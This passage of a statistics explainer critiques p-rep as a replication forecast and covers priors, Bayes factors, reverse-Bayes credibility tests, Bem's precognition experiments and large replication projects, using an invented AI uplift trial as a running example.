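The shape of the prior is open to argument as well. The supernatural researcher's effects are exactly zero, and many statisticians doubt that real treatments ever have an effect of exactly zero. *How large should the next study be?* (2022), a paper on planning replication studies, quotes John Tukey's remark that the effects of two treatments always differ "in some decimal place". This doesn't rescue p-rep. If true uplifts have a spread of 1 point around zero, none of them need be exactly zero, and the chance that a repeat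 of the invented trial is positive is still only .51. (Some priors do give extra weight to exactly no effect, and they follow a different formula.)

### Simulated research careers

How much the flat prior matters in practice depends on the kinds of effects researchers study. Iverson and colleagues examined this with two sets of simulations.

In the first, they fixed the true effect and compared the average p-rep over a million simulated studies with the true chance that two studies agree in sign. They did this for true effects from 0 to 2 standard deviations and for groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people. On average, p-rep was too high for small effects, too low for larger ones and about right for very large ones. With bigger samples, the same pattern appeared at smaller effects.

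The same comparison can be made for the invented trial, which has a standard error of 10 points. If the true uplift were zero, two such trials would agree in sign 50% of the time, and p-rep would average .70. With a true uplift of 5 points, they would agree 57% of the time and p-rep would average .71. Above a true uplift of about 11 points, the average p-rep becomes too low instead of too high. At 20 points, the trials would agree 96% of the time, but p-rep would average only .88. P-rep is therefore too optimistic when there is little or no effect to replicate, which is when optimism is most misleading.

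Researchers don't know the true effect in advance, however, and Killeen had proposed p-rep for those choosing between safer and riskier lines of work. The second set of simulations modelled those choices as four research strategies, each a distribution of true effect sizes with a centre and spread in standard deviations. Strategies A and B represented tenured risk-takers looking for small effects. C and D represented untenured researchers, who also study large ones. For each strategy, the computer drew a true effect, simulated a study of it and calculated p-rep, then compared p-rep with the true chance that a repeat would have the same sign as that study.

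In the first simulated experiment, the true effect was 0.28 and the study observed 0.90. The true chance of replication was .73, so p-rep was too high at .90. In the second, the true effect was −0.51 and the study observed −0.31. The true chance of replication was .87, so p-rep was too low at .67. After a million experiments, Iverson and colleagues calculated the root mean square error, a kind of average distance between p-rep and the true chance of replication that gives extra weight to large misses.

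| People per group | A: centre 0, spread 0.3 | B: centre 0.2, spread 0.3 | C: centre 0, spread 0.8 | D: centre 0.2, spread 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .22 | .22 | .19 | .20 |
| 20 | .21 | .22 | .16 | .18 |
| 50 | .18 | .20 | .13 | .15 |
| 100 | .16 | .17 | .11 | .13 |

Errors of this size are large because p-rep can only range from .5 to 1. Even in the best case, with large effects and 100 people per group, p-rep averaged .94 and was typically off by .11.

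But these errors are a poor measure of the harm done by the flat prior, because the simulation scores each forecast against a probability calculated from the true effect, which no forecaster knows. Under Strategy A with ten people per group, someone who used the shrinkage formula with the right prior would still miss by about .2, so most of the .22 in the table comes from having only one small study. Iverson and colleagues partly acknowledge this, reporting that the right prior removes the bias from p-rep and lowers its values but would not fix its variability. They attribute the variability to the same-sign rule, which reduces every repeat to a yes or no. The rule probably contributes, but a single noisy result would make any forecast uncertain.

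The first set of simulations is the stronger evidence against the flat prior because it shows errors in a consistent direction. Random errors would tend to cancel over many studies, but these errors would lead a reader who relied on p-rep across a field of small effects to expect too many replications.

### The case for reporting only the data

Killeen answered the critics in the same volume of the journal. According to Lecoutre and colleagues, he gave two justifications for p-rep: Fisher's fiducial argument and a Bayesian argument with an uninformative prior. With the second, he conceded that there is a prior and defended his choice of it. Sanabria and Killeen developed this defence in 2007. They favoured the flat prior because it avoids "including information not specifically contained within the experiment itself" (quoted by Iverson and colleagues).

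This is a respectable position, and many Bayesians share it. Lecoutre and colleagues call such methods "fiducial Bayesian" and recommend them for scientific reporting, where the aim is to express only what the data contribute. Others call them "objective Bayesian analysis". Readers of a scientific paper have different background knowledge, and an author who built a personal prior into the headline figure would impose it on all of them.

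The flat prior also has a practical advantage. A reader can convert p-rep back into the z score and multiply it by θ / √(1 + θ) for whatever prior seems right to get their own forecast. If the author has already applied a prior, the reader has to undo it first. Suppose the invented trial's team used a prior with τ = 10 and published an uplift of 10 points instead of 20. A reader with the same prior who took this for raw data would apply that prior a second time and shrink the uplift to 6.7 points. People who combine many studies would run into this problem constantly.

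The argument for uniform priors has also continued since psychologists lost interest in p-rep. *Replacing P-values with frequentist posterior probabilities of replication* (2019) argues that the possible true values must have uniform priors in some circumstances. Its introduction repeats the well-known result that, under such a prior, the one-sided p-value equals the probability that the null hypothesis or something more extreme is true. For the invented trial, this would mean a 2.3% chance that the AI model gave no help or did harm. With τ = 10, the chance is 7.9%.

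The p-rep formula also has a use that doesn't involve a flat prior. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes a test of "intrinsic credibility" by the statistician Leonhard Held. The test takes a sceptical prior, centred on zero and just narrow enough to make the result non-significant, and checks whether the result would be surprising under that prior. Held's p-value for this test is exactly 2 × (1 − p-rep). One finding from RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, had a p-value of .0002, which gives .01 on Held's measure and a p-rep of .995. The invented trial gives .16, so it would fail at the usual level of .05. Using p-rep as a demanding standard for a surprising result seems better than reading it as a forecast.

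### Where the defence fails

Iverson and colleagues reply to Sanabria and Killeen that the experiment itself provides some prior information, which a flat prior discards. An effect size measured in standard deviations has a known scale, so anyone who understands the experiment expects 0.3 much more than 3 and doesn't expect 30 at all. A flat prior makes 0.5, 5, 50 and 500 equally likely. That expresses a reader's ignorance fairly well when a response time is reported without its unit, because the number could be 0.3, 3 or 30. Percentage points of uplift, like effect sizes, have a natural scale, and they also have a maximum, so the same objection applies to using a flat prior for them.

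It is also hard to say where "the experiment itself" ends. Suppose a team tests eighty people in March and finds no difference, then tests another eighty in June and finds a 20-point difference. If the team treats these as two experiments, the June result has a p-rep of .92. If it treats them as one experiment with 160 people, the estimate is 10 points with a standard error of 7.1, and the chance that another eighty people would show a positive difference is .79. Both calculations use a flat prior, so the whole gap comes from how the team labelled its data. It is reasonable to leave March out of a summary of the June data, but not out of a forecast, because someone who bet on a positive difference in the next trial at odds based on .92 could expect to lose money to anyone who also used the March data.

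Some of p-rep's defenders seem to accept this when a decision depends on the answer. For planning a new study, Lecoutre and colleagues suggest combining the results of several earlier experiments, where they exist, to get a suitable distribution for the unknown effect. That is an informative prior, meaning one built from earlier results or other knowledge. The same reasoning seems to apply to a safety team deciding what to do about a model, because the team is making a forecast even if it doesn't plan to run the trial again.

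Killeen's worry about disagreement remains, because somebody has to choose τ. That choice can be based on past trials rather than a personal guess. *How large should the next study be?* estimates a prior from a large collection of medical trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, and compares it with the uniform prior for judging whether a trial has the direction of an effect right. Uplift trials are still too few and too inconsistent to provide such an estimate. Two careful teams could start from spreads of 5 and 20 points and forecast a positive repeat of the invented trial at .64 and .88, and they could not tell from the trial's own data which of them was right.

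## How much prior support a surprising result needs

The teams that started from spreads of 5 and 20 points both assumed that the AI model makes at least some difference to novices. A more sceptical team might see a good chance that it makes none. A bell-curve prior can't express this because it is continuous, so it gives no probability to any single value, including zero. The sceptical team needs a prior that combines a probability of no effect with a curve for how large the effect could be if there is one. "No effect" can include effects too small for the trial to detect, so Tukey's remark that two treatments always differ in some decimal place is only a weak objection to this approach.

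### The Bayes factor

The **Bayes factor** is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The invented trial estimated an uplift of 20 points, with a standard error of 10. Here, the first hypothesis is that the true uplift comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 10 points, and the second is that the true uplift is zero.

If there is no effect, the observed difference comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The height of that curve at 20 points is 0.0054. If there is an effect, uncertainty about its size adds to the variance. The total variance is 200, so the standard deviation is 14.1 points and the height of the curve at 20 points is 0.0104. Dividing 0.0104 by 0.0054 gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of an effect.

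In general, with g = τ²/σ²,

Bayes factor = exp((g / (1 + g)) × z² / 2) / √(1 + g)

*Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* gives the reciprocal of this formula, which is the Bayes factor in favour of no effect. In the version used here, which favours an effect, the exponential grows with z. Dividing by √(1 + g) lowers the factor for wide priors, because they put much of their probability on large effects that the trial did not find.

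The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, where the prior odds are the prior probability divided by one minus itself. Someone who started at even odds would end up at 1.9 to 1, a 66% chance that the effect is real, while someone who started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, would end up at about 1 to 10, a 9% chance. Harold Jeffreys, who developed these tests, described evidence this weak as worth "a bare mention".

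The forecast for the repeat is an average over the two hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the effect is real, the shrinkage formula gives a .79 chance of the same sign, and if it isn't, the chance is .50. The next table shows this calculation, along with the same calculation for two of the stricter rules.

| Chance of an effect before the trial | After the trial | Same sign in a repeat | Significant again | Above 15 points |
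|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | .09 | .53 | .04 | .09 |
| 20% | .32 | .60 | .09 | .16 |
| 50% | .66 | .69 | .15 | .25 |
| 80% | .88 | .76 | .19 | .31 |

Even the reader who was 80% sure beforehand ends up well below the .92 given by p-rep.

### The most favourable alternative

A defender of the result could object that the spread of 10 points is arbitrary. Wagenmakers and Grünwald (2006), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Hypothesis Testing*, avoided this problem by calculating the largest Bayes factor that any alternative could produce. It comes from what they call a "crystal-ball" prior, which nobody could honestly hold in advance because it puts all of its probability on exactly the effect that the study went on to observe. The factor is exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 for a p-value of .05. Someone who started at even odds would still give the null hypothesis a probability of .128.

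They compare this .128 with 1 − p-rep, which is .08, as a sign that p-rep overstates the evidence. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because .128 is the chance that there is no effect and .08 is the chance that a repeat has the opposite sign. Under the crystal-ball prior, the chance that a repeat has the same sign is .914, and p-rep is .917. So the bound of 6.8 is a good reason not to treat p = .05 as near-proof of an effect, but it hardly counts against p-rep. The real objection to p-rep comes from more realistic priors.

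Wagenmakers and Grünwald were otherwise sympathetic to Killeen. They shared his dislike of null-hypothesis tests and credited p-rep with solving the misinterpretation of p-values. That credit looks generous now, because the journal's authors later miscalculated p-rep and its readers misunderstood it.

### The same p-value from a larger sample

One example of a realistic prior involves a taste test in which a participant tries to tell which of two drinks contains sugar. The number of tastings ranges from 50 to 10,000, and in each case the count of correct answers just reaches p = .05. That takes 32 correct answers (64%) with 50 tastings and about 5,098 (51%) with 10,000. The value of p-rep is .92 in both cases.

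Suppose the alternative to guessing is that every rate of correct answers from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After 50 tastings, the data are roughly as probable under guessing as under this alternative. After 10,000, they are about 12 times as probable under guessing, because 51% is close to the rate guessing produces and far from most of the rates the alternative allows. Wagenmakers and Grünwald found that the evidence for guessing grew with the sample under all three realistic priors they tried. For most sample sizes, a result that was just significant favoured guessing.

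The same is true of the invented uplift trial. Every row of the next table has a z score of 2, a p-rep of .92, the same 10-point spread for real effects, and prior odds of 1 to 1.

| People in the trial | Observed uplift | Bayes factor for an effect | Chance of an effect | Same sign in a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 points | 1.9 | .66 | .69 |
| 320 | 10 points | 2.2 | .69 | .76 |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 1.3 | .57 | .74 |
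| 8,000 | 2 points | 0.72 | .42 | .68 |
| 800,000 | 0.2 points | 0.07 | .07 | .53 |

The last row shouldn't be taken too literally. A trial that large can distinguish zero from a fifth of a point, so it matters whether "no effect" means exactly zero. Real treatments may well differ by a fifth of a point, which is too small a difference to matter to a safety team.

The Bayes factor depends only on z and the ratio of τ to σ, so for a given z, widening the prior has the same effect as enlarging the trial. With eighty people, the factor is 1.3 for a prior spread of 50 points and 0.72 for a spread of 100. Gallistel (2009), in *The Importance of Proving the Null*, points out that vaguer alternatives generally favour the null more, and recommends calculating the odds over a range of alternatives. For the invented trial, the factor peaks at 2.2 with a spread of about 17 points, so starting from even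 odds, no bell-curve prior centred on zero can make the effect more than 69% likely.

Someone who is sure that the model can't make novices worse could use only the positive half of the curve. With a spread of 10 points, this raises the factor from 1.9 to 3.5, which is still weak evidence.

A completely flat prior has infinite spread, which drives the Bayes factor for an effect to zero whatever the data. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The same prior makes p-rep overestimate the chance of replication, so it is hard to defend as neutral.

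### Is p-rep an upper bound?

Iverson, Wagenmakers and Lee applied this reasoning to replication in *A model-averaging approach to replication*. Model averaging forecasts the repeat under each hypothesis and weights the forecasts by the posterior probabilities, as in the first table above. They concluded that p-rep is an upper bound on the chance that a repeat has the same sign. They found that it can be too high by 30% or more if the null and the alternative are equally likely beforehand. The invented trial fits this, since its p-rep of .92 is a third higher than the averaged forecast of .69.

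For surprising results, p-rep seems to be an upper bound, because they lack strong earlier evidence for an effect of about the observed size. When a result does have that support, p-rep can be too low. For example, a prior centred on 20 points with a spread of 5 gave a forecast of .97.

Killeen replied to Wagenmakers and Grünwald in *The Problem with Bayes*, in the same issue of *Psychological Science*. In *Beyond statistical inference*, also from 2006, Killeen agreed that a rational decision requires the probability that the null is true given the data, but objected that in practice this probability depends on priors, which are "difficult to estimate" and which many statisticians don't want to use. This is true, but p-rep doesn't avoid the difficulty, because leaving out the possibility of no effect amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

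In 2010, Killeen and Lecoutre responded to the simulations by Iverson, Lee and Wagenmakers, defending the version of p-rep that allows for heterogeneity. The critics replied in *The random effects prep continues to mispredict the probability of replication* (2010) that the results offered to support it were incorrect, and conceptually limited even after correction. This version also leaves out the no-effect hypothesis. With 10 points of heterogeneity, it gives .84 for the invented trial, compared with .69 from even odds without heterogeneity.

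Serlin argued in 2010 that data can disprove a theory but never support one, according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *P-rep, its definition and problems associated with its use*. That would rule out using either p-rep or a Bayes factor to support an effect.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

People often find it hard to say how likely an effect was before the trial. It may be easier to say how sure they would need to be before acting, which depends on how bad it would be to act on a false result or ignore a true one. Dividing the required posterior odds by the Bayes factor then gives the required prior odds.

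Suppose a safety team wants to be 90% sure that the uplift is real, or odds of 9 to 1. Under the most favourable alternative, the invented trial's z score of 2.0 gives a Bayes factor of 7.4, slightly above the 6.8 for a z score of 1.96. Dividing 9 by 7.4 gives prior odds of 1.2, so the team must have been at least 55% sure before the trial. Under the stated alternative, with a spread of 10 points, it must have been at least 82% sure, and finding an effect would hardly have surprised it.

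If the team started at 1%, it would need a Bayes factor of 9 × 99 = 891. Even under the crystal-ball prior, that takes a z score of 3.7, which in a trial of eighty people means an observed uplift of 37 points. Under a prior with a spread of 10 points, it takes a z score of 5.3, or an uplift of 53 points. Quadrupling the trial to 320 people lowers the z score needed under the second prior to 4.4 and halves the standard error to 5 points, so an uplift of 22 points is enough. The original trial found an uplift close to that, so a sceptical team could be persuaded if a trial of 320 people produced a similar effect.

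The statistician I. J. Good published what may be the first calculation of this kind in 1950, about extrasensory perception (ESP). Suppose someone correctly guesses a series of random digits from 0 to 9. If ESP makes success certain, each correct digit is ten times as probable under ESP as under chance, so n correct digits give a Bayes factor of 10 to the power n. ESP becomes more likely than not when this factor exceeds the prior odds against it. Someone who starts with odds of 1 in 1,000 for ESP therefore needs more than three correct digits, and someone who starts with odds of 1 in 10²⁰ needs more than 20. A person who can't name a prior can ask what result would change their mind and calculate the prior from the answer. Good called this the device of imaginary results, because nobody has to run the experiment.

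Some Bayesians object that working backwards lets people pick whatever prior gives the conclusion they want. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* argues that the method need not be used that way. The person using it has to justify the calculated prior using outside knowledge, and the conclusion is weak if that justification is weak.

The same review applies the method to the false positive risk, the probability that there is no effect given the observed p-value. With an alternative centred on zero, this risk is 5% at p = .05 only for someone who was already at least 90% sure of the effect, although many scientists believe it is 5% whenever p = .05. At p = .005, someone needs to have been only 63% sure for the risk to be 5%.

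### Matthews's analysis of credibility

Robert Matthews developed a version of reverse-Bayes that needs only a published confidence interval. It asks how sceptical a reader would have to be for a significant result to stop being convincing. The sceptic's prior is a bell curve centred on zero, just narrow enough that the posterior's 95% interval touches zero. If the study's interval runs from L to U, then 95% of this prior lies between −S and S, where

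S = (U − L)² / (4 × √(U × L))

For the invented trial, L is 0.4 and U is 39.6, so S is 96.5 points. A reader therefore needs almost no scepticism to find the result unconvincing. They need only believe that the true uplift probably lies between −96.5 and 96.5 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. This prior carries as much information as an earlier trial of about three people that found no difference.

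The steroid finding from RECOVERY, the COVID-19 trial, is much harder to dismiss. A sceptic could do so only by believing that steroids were unlikely to reduce the odds of death by more than about 16%. That prior is equivalent to a trial of over 2,000 patients in which the treatment made no difference. The method lets critics and defenders debate specifically whether outside evidence supports that much doubt.

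An unexpected finding may have no outside evidence to check it against. Matthews proposed the original form of Held's intrinsic credibility test for these cases. A result passes if its estimate lies outside the range from −S to S, which happens when the p-value is below about .013.

Held (2018), in *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005*, made the test stricter by allowing for error in the estimate. The stricter test compares the estimate with the results a sceptic would expect to see, whose variance is the prior variance plus the sampling variance. The requirement becomes z² ≥ 2 × 1.96², so z must be at least 2.77 and p below .0056. This is close to the threshold of .005 that a large group of researchers had recently proposed for claims of new discoveries. A quick way to check the requirement without a p-value is to see whether the upper end of the confidence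 interval is less than 5.8 times the lower end. The invented trial fails this check because its upper end is 99 times its lower end.

The factor of 2 in Held's requirement comes from the same doubling of the variance as in p-rep, so a result that just passes at the 5% level has a p-rep of .975. Held warns that reading this figure as a replication probability assumes the null hypothesis is false. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) describes the test as evaluating the original study as if a replication had produced exactly the same result, which is a favourable assumption when luck may have contributed a lot to the result.

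Intrinsic credibility also can't replace a prior probability. A result with a z score of 2.77 passes the test, but its Bayes factor is at most 47, so someone who gave the effect a 1% chance of being real beforehand would be no more than 32% sure of it afterwards. The test is a useful minimum standard for an unexpected finding. *p-Values for Credibility* (Held, 2017) proposes a second p-value that takes outside evidence into account where it exists.

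### Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Most reversed the order of a familiar experiment. In one, people took a memory test and then practised some of the words, and Bem reported that they had remembered those words better on the test. Eight of the nine results were significant in one-tailed tests. Across all nine, the combined z score was 6.66 and the mean effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

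Wagenmakers, Wetzels, Borsboom and van der Maas reanalysed the data with Bayes factors and concluded that there was no good evidence for precognition. The Bayes factor favoured chance in four of the nine experiments, and the largest factor for precognition was 5.88. They put their prior odds against precognition at 99,999,999,999,999,999,999 to 1.

The Bayes factors depend on the other half of the prior, the curve for how large the effect would be if it existed, and not on those enormous odds. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson criticised the sceptics' choice of curve, a standard Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with much thicker tails. It gives a .57 probability to effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more and .06 to effects above 10. Effects in psychology are typically around 0.2 or 0.3, and if precognition had an effect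 of 0.8, people would have noticed long ago. Bem and his coauthors used a bell curve, and also tried a narrower Cauchy curve, each with 90% of its weight on effects below 0.5. Multiplying the nine Bayes factors together gave very different results.

| Curve for real effects | Share of its weight above 0.8 | Combined Bayes factor for precognition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Cauchy | 57% | 0.63 |
| Cauchy, 90% below 0.5 | 6% | 1,964 |
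| Bell curve, 90% below 0.5 | 1% | 13,669 |

Bem and colleagues were right that the sceptics' prior gave too much weight to huge effects, which made the null look better than it should have. But multiplying the Bayes factors from the nine experiments matters as much as the choice of prior. It treats the effect in each experiment as a separate draw from the prior, so a wide prior lowers the combined Bayes factor once for each experiment. If all nine experiments instead measured a single effect, even the standard Cauchy prior would give a Bayes factor of very roughly a hundred million in favour of precognition.

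They also calculated that a reader would need a prior probability for precognition of 10⁻⁸ or lower to remain about 95% sure that it doesn't exist. This figure uses only the positive half of their curve, which nearly doubles each of the nine factors and so multiplies the product by several hundred. The sceptics had stated far longer odds against precognition, so they could have accepted the reply's curve and all of its arithmetic without changing their minds.

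*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025) reports a replication of Bem's test in which people guess the position of an erotic picture before a computer has chosen it. The analyses were registered in advance, and the replication found no effect. With a prior labelled BUJ, evidently after Bem, Utts and Johnson, the data in one of the main conditions were 38 times as probable under chance as under precognition. Sham trials, included to check the procedure for bias, also showed no effect.

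A factor of 38 easily outweighs the 4.94 that Bem and colleagues calculated for the original version of this experiment, but not the 13,669 for all nine experiments. Someone who multiplied the factors would still favour precognition by about 360 to 1, which suggests that something was wrong with the 13,669.

### What the Bayes factor leaves out

The factor of 13,669 compares precognition with pure chance. It leaves out a third possibility, that a flaw in the experiments or their reporting produced the positive results. Bem wrote in the original article that sceptical readers might reasonably suspect "some unknown flaw or artifact" in an unfamiliar analysis before they believed in precognition. Wagenmakers and other Bayesians later conceded in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* that selective reporting distorts Bayes factors just as it distorts p-values, and presented the exchange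 over Bem's experiments as a subtle example.

The third possibility, a flaw in the study, limits how much any single result can raise the chance that an effect is real. Suppose that before an uplift trial, a team sees a 1% chance of a real effect, a 5% chance of a serious flaw (perhaps the AI group saw some of the answers) and a 94% chance of neither. If a flaw is as likely as a real effect to produce a large difference, the flaw remains five times as likely to be the explanation however large z becomes. The chance that the effect is real therefore can't rise above one in six.

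A repeat with the same flaw would probably succeed too, so the team could correctly forecast a successful replication and still be wrong about the model. To get past one in six, the team needs a trial that would come out differently if the flaw were responsible, such as one with new tasks whose answers nobody has seen, rather than the same design with more people.

### Putting a number on "extraordinary"

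Bayes factors let us put numbers on the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The next table shows how much evidence is needed to be 90% sure of an effect from different starting probabilities, if flaws can be ruled out. The third column uses the crystal-ball prior, and the fourth uses the best bell curve centred on zero.

| Prior chance of an effect | Bayes factor needed | Smallest z, any alternative | Smallest z, curve centred on zero |
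|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 81 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 891 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 8,991 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| One in a million | 9 million | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 9 × 10²⁰ | 9.8 | 10.1 |

The required z score rises slowly as the prior falls. Lowering the prior from 1% to one in a million, a factor of ten thousand, adds only about 2 to z. A moderately larger trial can therefore often bring two people whose priors differ by a factor of ten to agreement. Bem's combined z score of 6.66 would have been enough for someone whose prior was one in a million. In practice, the possibility of a flaw usually becomes the main obstacle long before that.

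A sceptic can always choose a row with prior odds so low that no realistic data will matter, as Bem and colleagues complained. Good's digits can help check whether the sceptic really believes such a prior. With prior odds of 1 in 10²⁰, nineteen consecutive correct digits would still leave ESP at odds of only 1 in 10. Most people would be impressed long before the nineteenth digit, although many would suspect cheating. Someone who chooses very long odds may really distrust the experiment, in which case it would be clearer to assign a separate probability to the experiment being flawed.

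Enthusiasts aren't in a better position to choose a prior, and a field's average success rate doesn't settle the choice either. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* points out that an average prior for biomedical hypotheses depends on the mix of hypotheses in the literature, because some kinds are more likely to be true than others. A single hypothesis may be far from the average.

A reviewer of Bem and his coauthors' reply to Wagenmakers asked how a whole profession could agree on priors. They answered that all statistical modelling involves subjective choices, and that readers who reject a prior can reject the conclusion. This works reasonably well in a journal, because an author can publish the Bayes factor for several alternatives and let readers supply their own prior odds.

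A safety team has to settle on a single prior probability that an effect is real, and it would do better to choose it before seeing the result. Good's device lets the team derive that prior from a hypothetical result. Suppose the team agrees in advance that an uplift of 35 points in an eighty-person trial would lead it to give a real effect even odds. Assuming a spread of 10 points for real effects, this implies a prior of about 6%. If the trial then finds an uplift of 20 points, the team should put the chance of a real effect at about 11%.

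## How forecasts from single results fared in real replications

To test whether single results can predict their own replications, researchers must calculate a forecast for each of many studies and then repeat them all. Killeen's three meta-analyses only compared averages. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), which provided much better data.

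The original studies all came from 2008 issues of three journals, including *Psychological Science*, which was probably still recommending p-rep at the time. Replication teams chose articles from a pool and usually repeated the last experiment in each. They used the original materials where they could get them, consulted the original authors, and registered their plans publicly. Their samples gave 92% power on average to detect an effect as large as the original estimate.

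At that rate, about 89 of the 97 originally significant findings should have been significant again. Only 35 (36%) were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from .403 to .197.

P-rep forecasts only the sign of a repeat's effect, so the 36% doesn't directly contradict it. But the bell curve behind p-rep also predicts how large each repeat's effect will be, and statisticians soon compared that prediction with the data.

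### Inside the prediction interval

Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, objected to the news coverage of the 36% figure. They calculated a 95% prediction interval for each repeat, which is the range that should contain its result 95% of the time:

d₁ ± 1.96 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here d₁ is the original estimate, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the original and the repeat. This is the same forecast p-rep makes, with the same flat prior, adjusted for repeats whose sample size differs from the original's. In *Prediction Interval*, Spence and Stanley (2016) derived versions for means, correlations and standardized differences.

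Patil and colleagues found that 77% of the repeats fell inside their 95% intervals, and concluded that the project's results were statistically consistent with what one might expect. That conclusion seems too generous, because only about 5% of the repeats would have fallen outside if the forecasts had been right, and 23% did.

When the original study was small, a repeat that falls inside the prediction interval is also weak evidence that the original effect was real. For an equal-sized repeat of the invented uplift trial, the interval runs from −7.7 to 47.7 points, so it would include a repeat in which the AI group did 5 points worse. If the AI made no difference, 78% of such repeats would still fall inside the interval. Making the repeat a hundred times larger only narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 39.7 points, because the error in the original trial remains. With no effect, 38% of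 these larger repeats would still fall inside it.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington and colleagues, 2021) also notes that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. In that project, 56 of 97 positive effects passed the prediction-interval test. Patil and colleagues recognized this problem in their 2015 Simply Statistics blog post, *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, which noted that many of the psychology studies had very small samples, making it hard to tell failed replications from chance variation.

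### How much evidence each pair contained

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016) reports Bayes factors for 72 of the original studies and their replications. Etz and Vandekerckhove compared the hypothesis of no effect with a bell curve of possible effects, centred on zero with a spread of one standard deviation. They counted a Bayes factor of 10 or more as strong evidence.

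In 46 of the 72 pairs (64%), neither study gave strong evidence either way. Both gave strong evidence for an effect in only 8 pairs. Only the original did in 11 pairs, and only the repeat did in 7. In all 18 of these, the study with the strong evidence had the larger sample. Etz and Vandekerckhove concluded that many effects failed to replicate because the original evidence for them was too weak.

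No repeat gave strong evidence that an effect was absent, but this result depends on which alternative is compared with no effect. When Etz instead used an effect of about the size originally reported as the alternative, roughly 20% of the repeats strongly favoured no effect. Those repeats were good evidence against the original estimates, although they couldn't rule out a smaller effect.

Etz and Vandekerckhove also corrected for journals' preference for significant results by averaging over four models of how journals treat non-significant ones, ranging from publishing them all to publishing none. The correction reduced the number of original studies with strong evidence for an effect from 31 to 19.

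### What selection does to an estimate

Suppose that the AI model's true uplift is 5 points and many teams run the invented trial, each with a standard error of 10 points. The 19.6 points needed for significance are 1.46 standard errors above the true uplift, and about 7% of the trials get that far by luck. The average estimate among those trials is

5 + 10 × 0.137 / 0.072 = 24 points,

where 0.137 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.46 and 0.072 is the share of the curve beyond it. Someone who saw only the significant trials would think the uplift was nearly five times its true size, even if every team had done its work honestly.

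| True uplift | Trials that reach 19.6 points | Average estimate in those trials | Chance that a repeat is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 23.4 points | .50 |
| 5 points | 7% | 24.1 points | .69 |
| 10 points | 17% | 24.9 points | .84 |
| 20 points | 52% | 27.7 points | .98 |
| 40 points | 98% | 40.5 points | >.99 |

In the first four rows, the true uplift varies from 0 to 20 points, but the average significant estimate varies by only about 4 points. The number of nonsignificant trials would be far more informative, but those trials tend to go unpublished. P-rep is at least .917 for every significant trial in the table.

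Selection also helps explain why the psychology replications had a calculated power of 92% but a success rate of 36%. Suppose a team reads about a 24-point uplift and plans a replication with 92% power to detect it. The team needs about 157 people, roughly twice the original number. If the true uplift is 5 points, the replication has about a 10% chance of a significant positive result. Etz and Vandekerckhove similarly thought that many of the psychology replications were too small because the teams based their sample sizes on inflated estimates.

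Gelman was not surprised by the psychology results. He wrote that published estimates will tend to be too high as long as researchers selectively report statistically significant comparisons.

Combining published studies doesn't necessarily remove this bias. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, cite a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large, on average, as multi-laboratory replications. In one of their own examples, infants' preference for the way adults speak to babies, a meta-analysis of 34 studies put the effect at 0.67 standard deviations, while 67 laboratories following a shared plan found 0.35. A prior built from published results can therefore also overestimate the effect. Li and colleagues' forecasts were better calibrated when they assumed some publication bias and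 corrected for it, although this only partly solved the problem.

### Whether shrinkage and heterogeneity improved the forecasts

Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, tested the flat prior against alternatives. For 143 pairs of original and replication studies from four replication projects, they forecast each replication's result from the original estimate and the two sample sizes. Their simplest method was the one Patil and colleagues had used, and the others added shrinkage, heterogeneity, or both.

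They chose a single default value for heterogeneity, which allowed true effects to vary between studies by roughly the size of a medium effect in psychology. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) uses a similar model but treats heterogeneity as unknown.

The next table shows how many repeats were significant and how many each method predicted would be. Two of the projects also ran prediction markets, in which researchers bet on which findings would replicate.

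| Project | Repeats | Significant | Flat prior | Shrinkage and heterogeneity | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 73 | 24 | 55.4 | 45.9 | none |
| Social sciences | 21 | 13 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 13.3 |
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Philosophy | 31 | 23 | 27.8 | 24.1 | none |

The flat prior predicted too many significant replications in all four projects, and more than twice the actual number in psychology. Using both corrections brought the forecasts close to the actual numbers in economics and philosophy, but the psychology forecast was still nearly double.

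In psychology, the correction for shrinkage alone lowered the predicted number from 55.4 to 49.2, while the correction for heterogeneity alone lowered it only to 53.5. The heterogeneity correction improved the prediction intervals more than shrinkage did. In the psychology and social science projects, the flat prior's 95% intervals contained only 67% to 70% of the repeats. Shrinkage raised this to 75% or 76%, and adding heterogeneity raised it to between 88% and 95%.

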